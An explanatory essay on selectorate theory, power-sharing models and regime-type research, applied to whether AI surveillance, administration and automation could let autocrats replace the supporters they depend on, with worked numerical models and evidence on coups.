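# Selectorate theory, power-sharing models and regime types as guides to how AI changes autocracies

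## Why does a dictator need other people, and which of them could AI replace?

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a state in which one person or a small group rules without having to win free elections. Dictatorships govern roughly 40 percent of the world's countries, according to *How Dictatorships Work* by Geddes, Wright and Frantz. Political scientists have three main ways of explaining how these rulers stay in power. Selectorate theorists, following Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, look at how many supporters a ruler must keep paid, a group they call the winning coalition. Power-sharing and control models are about whether a ruler's allies can punish him for breaking a bargain with them. Scholars of regime types, including Geddes and her colleagues, sort dictatorships by whether a person, a military or a party rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters to all three approaches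 because each starts from the people a ruler depends on, and software can now do some of those people's work.

The idea that dictators depend on other people is old. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, a sixteenth-century French essay, La Boétie wondered how whole nations could suffer under a tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". The political scientist Milan Svolik writes in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that dictators rarely control enough resources to hold down the majority by themselves, so they typically rule with allies such as traditional elites, prominent party members or the generals in charge of repression. He calls these allies the ruling coalition, meaning the people who support a dictator and, together with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival.

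Bashar al-Asad of Syria is his opening example. Bashar trained as an ophthalmologist and was living in London when his older brother, the intended heir, died in a car accident in 1994. Bashar had no following and no military career. His father, Hafez, spent his last years eliminating potential challengers and assembling a coalition of old comrades-in-arms, business elites and officials of the ruling Baath Party who would back the succession. When Bashar became president in July 2000, he depended on people his father had chosen, who had their own reasons for supporting him.

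### What supporters do

Supporters do five kinds of work for a dictator. They use force, watch other people, run the state, produce revenue, and bring followers or institutions of their own.

Of the work a dictator needs from other people, the use of force is the kind whose absence shows most quickly. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another town, and the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed, he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and after a summary military trial soldiers executed him and his wife.

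Even soldiers who obey gain political leverage once the regime cannot survive without them, because, as Svolik points out, the resources that let them suppress the opposition also let them act against the regime. They often use this leverage to demand far more than they need to suppress the opposition. The Egyptian military, for example, runs a complex of commercial enterprises. In the 1950s the Honduran military won complete autonomy over its budget and leadership posts when it let Ramón Villeda Morales become president.

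A ruler has to identify his opponents before he can punish them, so he needs people to watch the population. Informers and secret police are the familiar examples, but people at the local level do this work too. In China, it falls to neighbourhood committees, local party cadres, community police stations and surveillance operatives. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) describe this network as long embedded in everyday life.

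A dictator also needs officials to collect taxes, staff the courts and carry out policy. He relies on them for much of what he knows about the country, and they have reasons to mislead him. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes local officials who underreport incidents when the leadership demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance.

A dictator also needs people to produce revenue. In most countries the state taxes workers and firms, and its dependence on them gives them some claim on the government. Rulers of oil states depend on taxpayers much less. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, cites these states to warn that governments living on taxes on AI capital instead of wages would lose their incentive to look after citizens. But the paper's claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty"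 is hard to reconcile with *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023), which describes Saudi citizens as receiving lucrative public-sector jobs in return for giving up political organization. A ruler who does not need his subjects' taxes may still have reason to pay them to stay out of politics.

Some allies bring a ruler the cooperation of people he could not reach on his own. King Hussein of Jordan offered the Muslim Brotherhood some influence over educational and religious policy, and the Brotherhood moved from denouncing the regime in the streets to pressing its demands in the legislature. Hussein gained the cooperation of people who listened to the Brotherhood. Leaders of ethnic groups, parties and former rebel forces can offer a dictator the same thing. A machine can do a clerk's filing, but this is the work that is hardest to imagine a machine doing, because it depends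 on trust, such as a clan's trust in its leader.

### Two problems, and how dictators fall

Svolik builds his theory on two conflicts facing a ruler who relies on all these people. The problem of authoritarian control is his conflict with the majority he excludes from power, and the problem of authoritarian power-sharing is his conflict with the allies who rule alongside him. The same army is involved in both, since soldiers who fire on a crowd help with control while their commanders are a power-sharing problem. Two features of dictatorship make both conflicts harder to settle. First, no independent authority can enforce an agreement between a dictator and his allies or repressive agents, which makes it difficult for anyone to commit credibly to a promise. Second, violence is always available as the final means of settling a dispute.

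Svolik checked the popular picture of dictators falling to crowds of protesters against the record of authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2008. He counted 316 who held office for at least a day and lost it by nonconstitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could clearly establish the cause for 303 of them.

| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
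|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders (coup) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

A coup here means forced removal by any insider, military or civilian. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts, and so does the 1966 overthrow of Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah by a group of officers. Coups still dominate when Svolik excludes leaders who lasted less than a year, so the result does not depend on weak rulers who fell quickly.

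The table understates the threat that crowds pose to dictators because it covers only leaders who fell. It leaves out protests that the police broke up and those that nobody dared to start. Uprisings account for few exits partly because soldiers, policemen and informers suppressed or deterred them. The series also stops in 2008, shortly before the Arab Spring, in which a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi of Libya.

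Even so, if every ruler in the data had owned an AI system that kept the population perfectly quiet, it would have removed the direct cause of only 62 exits, about a fifth of the total. It might also have prevented some coups, since unrest can embolden insiders. But most of the 205 leaders who fell to insiders would have needed protection from their colleagues, which a system that watches or pacifies the public does not provide.

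### A supporter's task and a supporter's power

AI can therefore "replace" a supporter by taking over what the supporter does or by ending the supporter's ability to remove the ruler. People who write about AI and dictatorship often don't distinguish between the two.

An informer in an apartment block, for example, reports which neighbours complain and who visits whom. If cameras and software provide the same information, the ruler can dismiss her without losing anything he needed. He is no safer from a coup, because she never had any means of deposing him.

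AI could plan a general's patrols, sort his intelligence and draft his orders, taking over much of his work. But his troops would still obey him, and he could still march them to the palace. His power to depose the ruler shrinks only if something changes about the troops or about his chance to plot unnoticed. For example, machines that take orders directly from the ruler could do the soldiers' work, or the general himself could come under surveillance.

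Rulers can also keep the people they need while making them less of a threat, and they did so long before computers. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who had himself taken power in a coup, kept his military small and underequipped, so that he still had an army but a less dangerous one. After the purges of the 1930s, Joseph Stalin's officials went on running the Soviet state but could no longer threaten him. Svolik calls this condition established autocracy, as opposed to contested autocracy, in which allies can still credibly threaten to rebel.

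A single informer has no leverage over the ruler, but the head of the secret police may have a great deal, because he receives thousands of informers' reports and decides what the ruler hears. Software that replaces the informers leaves him in his position. It may even strengthen him, since a few trusted technicians are easier to direct than a large network that could leak. How much safer the ruler becomes depends on who controls the software, not just on how many informers it replaces.

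### Which of these jobs AI does now

The strongest claim about AI and dictators is that AI could end their need for supporters altogether. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) briefly argues that dictators have needed a coalition to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need one if AI that followed their commands could perform the state's key functions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, develops the same idea. It argues that rulers' need for soldiers, civil servants and workers spreads power through society, and that AI loyal to one person could replace them all. It adds that this would take AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. AI has advanced considerably since then, so autocracies' current uses of it are a better guide to whom it could replace, and those uses differ sharply from job to job.

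AI has gone furthest in surveillance. Chinese authorities use facial recognition in public spaces and automated filters on social media, and in Xinjiang they combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems from conception to current use, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. AI surveillance is spreading to poorer states too. A March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, reported in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), found that 11 African governments had spent more than 2 billion dollars on it. However, spending is weak evidence of how much of the work AI does. In China, the best-equipped case, Carrozza and colleagues find that control still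 depends on the human network beneath the cameras and that recorded incidents of dissent have kept rising.

State offices have mostly used AI as an assistant. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reports that at least 72 Chinese local governments had deployed the language model DeepSeek by March 2025, but for customer and business services. An official in Shenzhen's Futian district told China Daily, a state newspaper, that each AI "employee" had a human supervisor who answered for whatever it did. He had every reason to reassure his staff, however, and both accounts date from early 2025, when officials already expected rapid expansion. Automation is further along in censorship, which was once slow work for human readers. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian policy institute ASPI, documents how the Chinese Communist Party uses language models to automate it.

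Dictators still need people to use force for them. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the hijab dress code. The cameras did not stop the women, and in January 2026 millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded thirty thousand. They are arguing that AI's power over populations is overrated, so one may discount their reading of the cameras. But even with AI surveillance, the government needed men willing to shoot.

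Replacing taxpayers is still a forecast. *Position* describes what governments might do after AI has displaced much of the workforce. AI may even be increasing the number of allies who have a base of their own. The political scientist José Kaire (2026) observes in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that Xi Jinping has put a close ally in charge of the commission that oversees China's technology sector, while the state promotes AI firms aligned with Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. If the sector produces rich and influential people whose success depends on Xi, they could become an alternative base of support and strengthen his position against the established elite. Kaire thinks no one yet knows the extent of this effect.

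## How does selectorate theory explain a ruler's hold on supporters?

Selectorate theory starts from the idea that the easier supporters are to replace, the less a ruler has to give them. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues set out the model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) and expanded it in a book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Kaire suspects that technology executives might give Xi Jinping an alternative base of support. If they do, the established elite becomes easier to replace and may settle for less.

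Selectorate theory describes every political system, democratic or not, by the size of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest set of selectorate members whose support keeps the leader in office. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate. In a dictatorship it may be the members of the ruling party, officers above a certain rank or, in an example from Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, the Saudi royal family. Even in a democracy, W can be well short of a majority. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an overview on the web forum LessWrong, quotes an example from the theory's originators. A prime minister in a two-party parliamentary system needs the support of half of the legislators, and each of them needs about half of the voters in a district, so W is roughly a quarter of S or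 less.

Rulers reward supporters with private goods, such as monopolies and kickbacks, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as the rule of law. Suppose a ruler has $1,000 and could spend it on a public good worth $20 to each resident. If his coalition of supporters has ten members, he can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If it has a hundred, each would get only $10 and would prefer the public good. At fifty members, the two options are worth the same. Most of what the theory predicts about good and bad government follows from this tradeoff.

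### How the bidding works

In the model, politics repeats over an infinite number of rounds, and the government has a fixed revenue, R, in each round. The ruler names a coalition, offers its members a mix of public and private goods, and keeps whatever he does not spend. A challenger then names a rival coalition, which must include at least one of the ruler's supporters, and makes a competing offer. The members of the selectorate choose between the two offers. The ruler falls only if he loses his winning coalition and the challenger assembles one.

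The challenger has nothing to lose, so he offers to spend all of R. If supporters cared only about the current round, the ruler would have to match that offer and would keep nothing. He can spend less because defectors risk losing their place in the coalition after a takeover. Every selectorate member has an affinity for each leader, which can be anything from friendship to shared ideology. Everyone knows who gets on with the present ruler, and he has already filled his coalition with those people. The challenger's favourites become known only once he is in office. He needs his defectors on the day of the takeover, but afterwards he will rebuild the coalition around the people he likes best, and a defector's chance of being one of them is W/S.

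A supporter therefore compares a steady income from the ruler with one large payment from the challenger, followed by only a chance of a place in the new coalition. If the coalition has ten members out of a selectorate of twenty, that chance is one in two. If it has ten out of ten thousand, the chance is one in a thousand. In selectorate theory, the resulting reluctance to defect is called the loyalty norm, although it has little to do with loyalty in the everyday sense, because supporters stay for fear of being left out. The ruler pays just enough to make his least attached supporter indifferent between the two offers.

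This explanation assumes that the ruler's supporters trust him to keep paying them, and that nobody trusts the challenger to do the same. But the supporters have no way to make the ruler pay next year, so power-sharing theorists would call the payment a spoils transfer rather than power-sharing.

### A simplified version in numbers

The published equation covers both public and private goods and lets members value each extra dollar less than the last. The version below, simplified for teaching, includes only private goods and assumes that members value every dollar equally. It also assumes that affinities are too weak to affect the size of the payments, and that the challenger spends all of R once and afterwards pays what the ruler pays now. A dollar next year is worth d dollars to a member today, where d, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

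Call the yearly payment to each member g. A member who stays loyal receives g every year, which is worth g/(1 − d) today. A member who defects receives R/W in the first year. After that, she has a W/S chance of receiving g every year, which is worth (W/S) × g × d/(1 − d) today. The ruler sets g so that the two choices are worth the same:

g/(1 − d) = R/W + (W/S) × g × d/(1 − d)

Solving for g gives the payment to each member:

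g = (R/W) × (1 − d)/(1 − dW/S)

There are W members, so the coalition as a whole receives a share of revenue equal to (1 − d)/(1 − dW/S).

In a simple example, a ruler has a yearly revenue of $1,000, a coalition of 10, a selectorate of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9. A coalition member who joins a challenger gets $100 in the first year, then a one-in-ten chance of a future income worth about $99 today. Together these are worth about $110 today, the same as $11 every year from the ruler. The ruler can therefore keep the coalition's support by paying each member about $11 a year, which costs $110 in total and leaves $890.

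| Coalition's share of revenue | W/S = 0.01 | W/S = 0.1 | W/S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient members (d = 0.9) | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Impatient members (d = 0.5) | 50% | 53% | 67% |

Coalition members' patience matters more here than the coalition's size. Members who care about the future value a secure place highly, so the ruler can pay them less now. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find the same in the full model and remark that "patience is not a virtue" if their theory is correct.

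The coalition's share also never falls below 1 − d, however small W becomes. Once the coalition is a small part of the selectorate, shrinking it further saves the ruler almost nothing and mainly benefits the remaining members. If he cuts the coalition in the example from ten members to five, his bill falls from about $110 to $105, and each remaining member's pay rises from $11 to $21.

The formula holds only when W is at most about half of S. Above that, the ruler can survive by keeping the challenger from forming a winning coalition, even without holding one himself, and several of the results reverse. The authors think such systems are rare, and few dictatorships come close to that point.

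### What the theory predicts

A ruler does best with a small coalition and a large selectorate. The authors take this to mean that leaders most prefer autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections, since almost anyone could then, with a very low probability, make it into the coalition. Coalition members want a small selectorate, which makes them harder to replace. Their view of W depends on where they start. In a small coalition, newcomers dilute everyone's rewards, so a king and his court can agree to keep the court small. Beyond a certain size, members gain from further expansion because it weakens the loyalty norm and forces the ruler to spend more, and the court and the king fall out. (The simplified formula has no such turning point within its range.)

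The best-known prediction is that leaders with small coalitions last longer. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democrats on average. The danger is greatest in an autocrat's first years, when supporters are still learning whom he will keep. But in the basic model the ruler always outbids his challenger, so the model alone cannot explain how long rulers last. The prediction about tenure depends on the added assumption that he saves unspent revenue and uses it to buy loyalty in a crisis. None of the 205 coups in Svolik's data could occur in the basic model, which explains why allies stay much better than why they rebel.

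Selectorate theory also predicts that governments with small coalitions will provide fewer public goods and have slower economic growth. It predicts more corruption too, partly because a ruler with a small coalition gains little from rooting it out. Where tax collection works badly, he may prefer to reward supporters by letting them take what they can, and he can steal more for himself. Such a ruler, known in the theory as a "reverse Robin Hood", is also expected to tax heavily, since he can compensate his few supporters for the economic damage.

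### When the excluded can revolt

In the original model, people outside the selectorate cannot threaten the ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add a revolutionary who promises these people a democratic government. Public goods make people more content, but some, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also help them organise a revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these core public goods.

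When a ruler's coalition is very small, citizens are unhappy but too disorganised to rebel, while under a large one they could organise but have little reason to. The ruler risks revolt in between, at coalition sizes from 39 to 662 in the model's numerical example. He can cut public goods until a revolt would probably fail, or raise them until hardly anyone wants one. In the example, he cuts them if the coalition is smaller than 494 and raises them if it is larger.

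A ruler is more likely to cut public goods when his revenue does not depend on citizens' work. Selectorate theory uses the term "free resources" for such revenue, which includes oil income and foreign aid. A dictator with an oil field can let the economy shrink and still pay his coalition. Taxes on AI capital, which *Position* warns about, would have the same effect if the AI industry needed few workers.

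To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared countries where protests, riots, strikes and similar events had increased over five years with countries where they had declined. Where unrest was rising and the coalition was the smallest on their scale, extra oil or aid worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a drop in core public goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. In large-coalition countries, it made no significant difference. The evidence that revolutionary threats cause this drop is weaker. Oil was linked at least as strongly to lost freedoms where unrest was falling, even though the theory implies no link there. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call their measure of revolutionary threat primitive.

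Their paper also explains why purges come as a surprise. A ruler would like a smaller coalition, and the survivors of a purge would be better off. But if members knew exactly where they ranked in the ruler's affections, those at the bottom would defect as soon as they expected a purge. If they don't know, each fears losing her place more than she values the higher pay. So the ruler has to act before anyone can respond. Six days after he took over the Iraqi presidency in July 1979, Saddam Hussein gathered the country's leading officials, announced that he had discovered a plot and read out the names of 68 supposed conspirators one at a time. Guards led them out, those still in the room cheered, and 22 of the accused were later executed.

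### Can anyone count W and S?

Selectorate theory is attractive because it is simple, and Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, agree that it is a useful starting point. But they doubt that it works for dictatorships. In a later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, they question whether the concepts of the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful at all where formal institutions for transferring power don't exist or make little difference.

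W/S is hard to measure because specialists disagree about who belongs to the selectorate, even in China, one of the most closely studied dictatorships in the world. The political scientist Susan Shirk argued that the party's Central Committee has some hold over the leaders in the Politburo, who in turn decide who sits on the committee. Another scholar, Yang, replied that she had neglected the party elders and the military. An error in W/S may not matter much for total spending, since ratios of 0.01 and 0.1 give nearly the same answer in the simplified formula with patient members. But the payment to each supporter and the predicted mix of public and private goods depend heavily on W itself.

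In their statistical work, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors estimate W, the size of the winning coalition, by giving a country points for features such as a nonmilitary government and competitive parties, rather than by counting coalition members. This measure has five possible values, and their measure of S, the size of the selectorate, has three. China, Vietnam and North Korea have identical scores for nearly the whole period covered. China and Vietnam became two of the world's fastest-growing economies while North Korea stayed poor, so coalition size measured this way cannot account for the difference.

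Other East Asian cases fit the theory no better. Gallagher and Hanson point out that, given the scores, the Philippines should have grown faster than Taiwan and South Korea between 1950 and 1970, but it grew more slowly. Taiwan and South Korea had small ruling groups that repressed labour while investing in schools and infrastructure. Their rulers needed a productive population because both faced a communist rival that claimed their territory and neither had natural resources to live on.

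The two critics trace these failures to the model's assumptions. One of them is that all selectorate members want the same things, so only the number of supporters matters, not who they are. By leaving out differences over policy, they write, "the model assumes away politics itself". Their main counterexample is Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Without enlarging the coalition, Deng gave more weight to provincial officials who gained from markets and foreign investment, and they supported further reform. Vietnam's reformers redrew provinces so that a larger share of the Central Committee would be on their side. A ruler who replaces one general with one technology executive keeps W the same but may govern quite differently.

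The revolution model has a problem of its own, which is that it treats schools and a free press as one good. A ruler in the model cannot provide more of the first and less of the second, yet this is roughly what China did. From 1997 to 2001 its state enterprises laid off more than 30 million people. The government expanded income support, often paid striking workers the wages and pensions they were owed, and arrested their leaders. Protests occurred, but only a handful joined workers from different workplaces. This objection seems to me the most damaging

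 one for any forecast about AI, since a ruler who can pick out the organisers more precisely can afford to be more generous to everyone else.

The statistical evidence for the theory is also in dispute. The measure of W is closely correlated with democracy (about 0.8), so tests of the theory have to show that coalition size matters even when democracy is held constant. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) found that the 2003 book had not done this. The book had used residualization, which replaces democracy with the part of it that W and S cannot predict. This credits W with everything it shares with democracy, so the estimate for W is the same as if democracy had been left out. When Clarke and Stone put democracy back in, 33 of the 70 coefficients they re-estimated either lost statistical significance or changed sign. The book had credited the largest coalitions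 with nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone found to be more than four times too high. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues 2008) accepted the criticism of residualization but not the conclusion that coalition size fails to predict public and private goods, and presented new tests that control for other elements of democracy. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical because the new tests still depend on poor measures of W and S. Even if the reply is right, it mostly concerns the difference between democracies and dictatorships, and a five-point scale is of little use for comparing dictatorships with one another.

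### Insiders who are unsure of the ruler

The loyalty norm depends on supporters feeling safer with the ruler than with a challenger. Stalin's colleagues had little reason to feel safe. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) considers insiders who are just as unsure of their place under the current ruler as they would be after a coup. The ruler then loses his advantage over the challenger, so he has to match the challenger's whole offer and keeps nothing for himself.

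Her numerical example has a coalition of 300 in a selectorate of 10,000. When insiders are sure of their places, the ruler provides 352 units of public goods, pays each member 43 units of private goods and keeps about 20,780, a fifth of his revenue. When they are equally unsure of both leaders, he provides 602 units of public goods, pays each member 52 and has nothing left. (The figures balance with a discount factor of 0.5 and a tax rate of 0.55, which the paper prints the wrong way round.)

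Zeilberger solves only these two extremes and expects most regimes to fall between them. The simplified formula can be extended to those regimes. If q is the chance a current supporter expects of having a place in any later year while the ruler stays, the coalition's share of revenue becomes (1 − d)/(1 − d + d(q − W/S)). With a discount factor of 0.9 and W/S at 0.1, the share is 11 percent when q is 1, 12 percent when q is 0.9 and 22 percent when q is 0.5. It reaches 100 percent when q falls to 0.1, the same chance that a challenger offers. A ruler can therefore make his allies slightly less secure without giving them much more revenue, but a ruler who purges at random has to give them far more.

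Zeilberger concludes that insiders who expect to survive may let purges go ahead, or even stir up trouble in their own ranks, because uncertainty means the ruler must give them more to keep their support. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect insiders to resist purges on average, because the loss of a place outweighs the larger rewards. The two views are compatible if some insiders are much more confident of surviving than others.

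The historical record only partly supports her model. She finds plenty of corruption in regimes that purged often, which fits the prediction of more private goods. The model also predicts more public goods, and she concedes that the rule of Stalin or of Uganda's Idi Amin appears to contradict this. One of her explanations is that such rulers had weakened their potential challengers so much that supporters had nobody to defect to. With no rival offer to match, a ruler does not have to give his supporters more to make up for their fear of being purged.

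## How do power-sharing models explain when allies can restrain a ruler?

In selectorate theory, a challenger is always ready with a rival offer, so a ruler's supporters can always switch sides. Power-sharing theorists study how allies keep or lose that option. They start from the commitment problem, which is that nobody can enforce a dictator's promises. Suppose a ruler promises a general the customs revenue of a port for putting down an uprising. Once the uprising is over, the ruler needs the general less and would rather keep the money. A general who expects this will hesitate to help.

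The allies could in principle set up an enforcer. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, explain that they don't because an authority strong enough to guarantee the bargain would also check the powers that the ruler and his allies want to monopolize. The only punishment left is the threat of rebellion, so when a ruler commits a small breach of the agreement, his allies must either try to overthrow him or put up with it.

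### When a rebellion is worth the risk

In a hypothetical regime, a ruler and his allies divide 100 units of spoils a year. He promised them 50 but now gives them only 10. If they rebel and win, they get 60. If they rebel and lose, the punishment is equivalent to losing 40. If their chance of success is p, rebelling is worth 60p − 40(1 − p), or 100p − 40, and not rebelling is worth 10. The allies therefore rebel only if p is greater than one half.

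The larger the cut, the lower the chance of success the allies need for rebellion to be worthwhile. If the ruler keeps his promise of 50, they need a better than 90 percent chance. If he cuts them to 30, they need more than 70 percent. Allies who think they have a 70 percent chance would rebel if he cut them to 10 but not if he cut them to 40.

This gives the ruler a reason to move in small steps, especially if each step weakens the allies. Suppose that every 10 units the allies lose lowers their chance of success the following year by ten percentage points, because they have less money for their followers and fewer friends in office.

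| Year | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | What rebelling is worth | What the ruler leaves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 30% | −10 | 0 |

The allies never gain by rebelling, yet by the fourth year they are down to 10 units. A cut that deep would have started a revolt in the first year. In the table, the allies look only one year ahead. Allies who foresaw the later cuts would do best to rebel at the first one, when their chances are highest. But the first cut is also the easiest to explain away. In Boix and Svolik's model, there is nothing to share in some years, and the ruler knows more about the government's finances than his allies do. Allies who receive less than they expected therefore can't be sure whether the year was poor or the ruler is cheating them.

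The example also treats the allies as one person, but each has to decide without knowing what the others will do. Loyalty is also risky, since an ally gets nothing if she stays loyal and the ruler falls. Boix and Svolik compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which the hunters catch the stag only if enough of them take part. If everyone knew exactly what a successful rebellion was worth, either general loyalty or general revolt could be self-fulfilling. Boix and Svolik assume instead that each ally has her own slightly inaccurate estimate, because people discuss treason in private. Under that assumption there is only one outcome, in which each ally rebels if her estimate is above a certain threshold.

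An ally right at the threshold for joining a rebellion doesn't know whether the other allies are more or less tempted than she is, so she treats every turnout from nobody to everybody as equally likely. If the rebellion needs a fraction f of the allies, she gives it a 1 − f chance of success. She joins if the challenger's offer is worth more than f × (b + r), where b is what the ruler pays her and r is the penalty for having joined a failed rebellion.

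In the example, a winner gets 60 and a loser gets −40, so r is 100. If the rebellion needs half of the allies, the threshold is 75 while the ruler keeps his promise and 55 after he cuts their payoff to 10. An offer of 60 therefore tempts them only after the cut. But if the rebellion needs 60 percent of the allies, the threshold after the cut is 66, and the same offer tempts none of them. A ruler who can survive slightly more desertions can therefore make a cut that would otherwise have removed him from power.

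Being the most powerful person in the regime does not guarantee safety, though. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, describe a model by Acemoglu and co-authors in which any group that outweighs the others can eliminate them, and nobody can make a binding promise to stop there. In one example, four people have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weakest can remove the strongest because together they have 12 and can trust one another afterwards. Any two of them could remove the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse, because the stronger could then remove her. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare this to the elimination of Lavrentii Beria by his Politburo colleagues after Stalin's death. If a fifth person with power of 20, whom Gehlbach and colleagues suggest thinking of as Stalin, joins the original four, all five survive.

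### Svolik's two kinds of autocracy

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) presents a model of dictatorship centred on the ruler's incentive to grab power, which Svolik developed further in his 2012 book. The ruler starts as first among equals, but his position gives him opportunities to acquire power at his allies' expense. They try to deter him by threatening a coup, which does not always work because a coup might fail. If he tries anyway and they remove him, a new ruler faces the same allies. Each successful power grab makes a ruler stronger, and after several his allies may be too weak to stop him.

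By then a contested autocracy has become an established one. Svolik finds the same distinction in Machiavelli, who wrote that the King of France could not take away his barons' privileges "without endangering himself", whereas the Turkish sultan's ministers were his slaves. Historians of China similarly say that Mao Zedong listened to interests within the system before 1958 and overrode them later.

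Svolik expects few rulers to get this far, since each must succeed several times. If every attempt carried a one-in-three risk of removal, only about 13 percent of rulers would survive five of them. But some rulers in every kind of dictatorship should succeed, stay in power for a long time, and lose it for reasons that have little to do with their allies. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising brought down Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Svolik's 205 coups should come mostly from contested autocracies.

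A ruler can sometimes take power quickly. The political scientists Timoneda and Chin find that large, rapid increases in a dictator's personal power follow failed coups. A failed coup gives the ruler both a motive and an opportunity to act against his allies. This is compatible with Svolik's reasoning, since a failed rebellion changes the balance of power at once. However, observers who watch for a slow accumulation of power may miss these sudden shifts.

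A constitution or ruling council can make a ruler's cheating easier to detect, but allies still need enough force to punish it. Chinese leaders under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao observed term limits and made decisions collectively, whereas similar institutions had failed to constrain Mao and Deng Xiaoping. Svolik argues that this was because Jiang and Hu each led one of two evenly matched coalitions, while Mao and Deng each had a following that no colleague could equal.

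Gehlbach and colleagues show with a model based on work by Roger Myerson that institutions help some rulers more than others. In the model, a ruler relies on two notables to help him survive. Without a council, each notable sees only her own pay, so he can cheat one and keep the other's support. With a council, both would find out and desert him. The threat makes him safer, because they can now believe his promises and are willing to fight for him. But only rulers of middling strength benefit. A weak ruler needs both notables, so they believe him even without a council. A very strong ruler is so likely to survive that each notable does best to support him even if he has cheated the other.

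### What counts as sharing power

Svolik defines power-sharing as an agreement over the spoils of joint rule, which covers almost any payment to an ally. Under Meng and colleagues' stricter definition, a ruler shares power only if he shares spoils and also shifts power so that breaking the deal would hurt him. They call sharing spoils alone a pure spoils transfer.

Two ministers, for instance, may have identical salaries, houses and cars. The ruler can dismiss the minister of culture with a phone call. But the minister of defence appoints officers and deals directly with the commanders of the troops, so he and his friends can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to remove him. Only the defence appointment passes the test, although a list of who received what would show no difference.

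The payments in selectorate theory do not count as power-sharing, because they give a supporter no power over the ruler the following year. Meng and colleagues put them in the same category as the public-sector jobs that Saudi Arabia gives its citizens.

A defender of selectorate theory can answer that coalition members can punish a ruler by defecting. In the simple one-period version of the theory that Gehlbach and colleagues present, a challenger can offer each supporter R/W, the revenue divided by the size of the winning coalition. A defector has a W/S chance of receiving it, where S is the size of the selectorate, so the ruler has to pay each member at least R/S. With revenue of $1,000 and a selectorate of 100, that is $10, and a ruler who paid $5 would lose his coalition and his office. A Saudi clerk who is unhappy with his salary can't make a comparable threat, so it is misleading to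 class him with members of the winning coalition.

However, the threat of defection only forces the ruler to match what a challenger would offer. If the ruler promised each member $50 and then paid $10, nobody would leave, because the challenger's offer is worth no more than $10. Accepting the ruler's money also does not change a member's leverage, whereas a general whom the ruler appoints minister of defence becomes more dangerous to cheat. Meng and colleagues are right that selectorate payments do not shift power, but the ruler pays supporters because they already have some. Anything that made defection impossible would hurt them in either theory.

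### Enforcement by institutions and enforcement by force

Meng and colleagues distinguish two ways of holding a ruler to a deal. One is institutional enforcement, in which he gives allies a role in decisions or accepts a body, such as a court, that can rule against him, and he would lose something by reversing this. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Parliament approved budgets for only one year at a time, with no automatic renewal. The Crown therefore had to return to Parliament for money whether or not anyone was threatening revolt.

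This works only where institutions are already strong, and few dictatorships have strong institutions. If a ruler can easily fill a court with friends, cancel an election or turn his party into a personal following, nobody will believe his promise not to. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22, since promises to delegate power are least believable where institutions are weak. Sudan's generals promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months, but in October 2021 they dissolved the government they shared with civilians.

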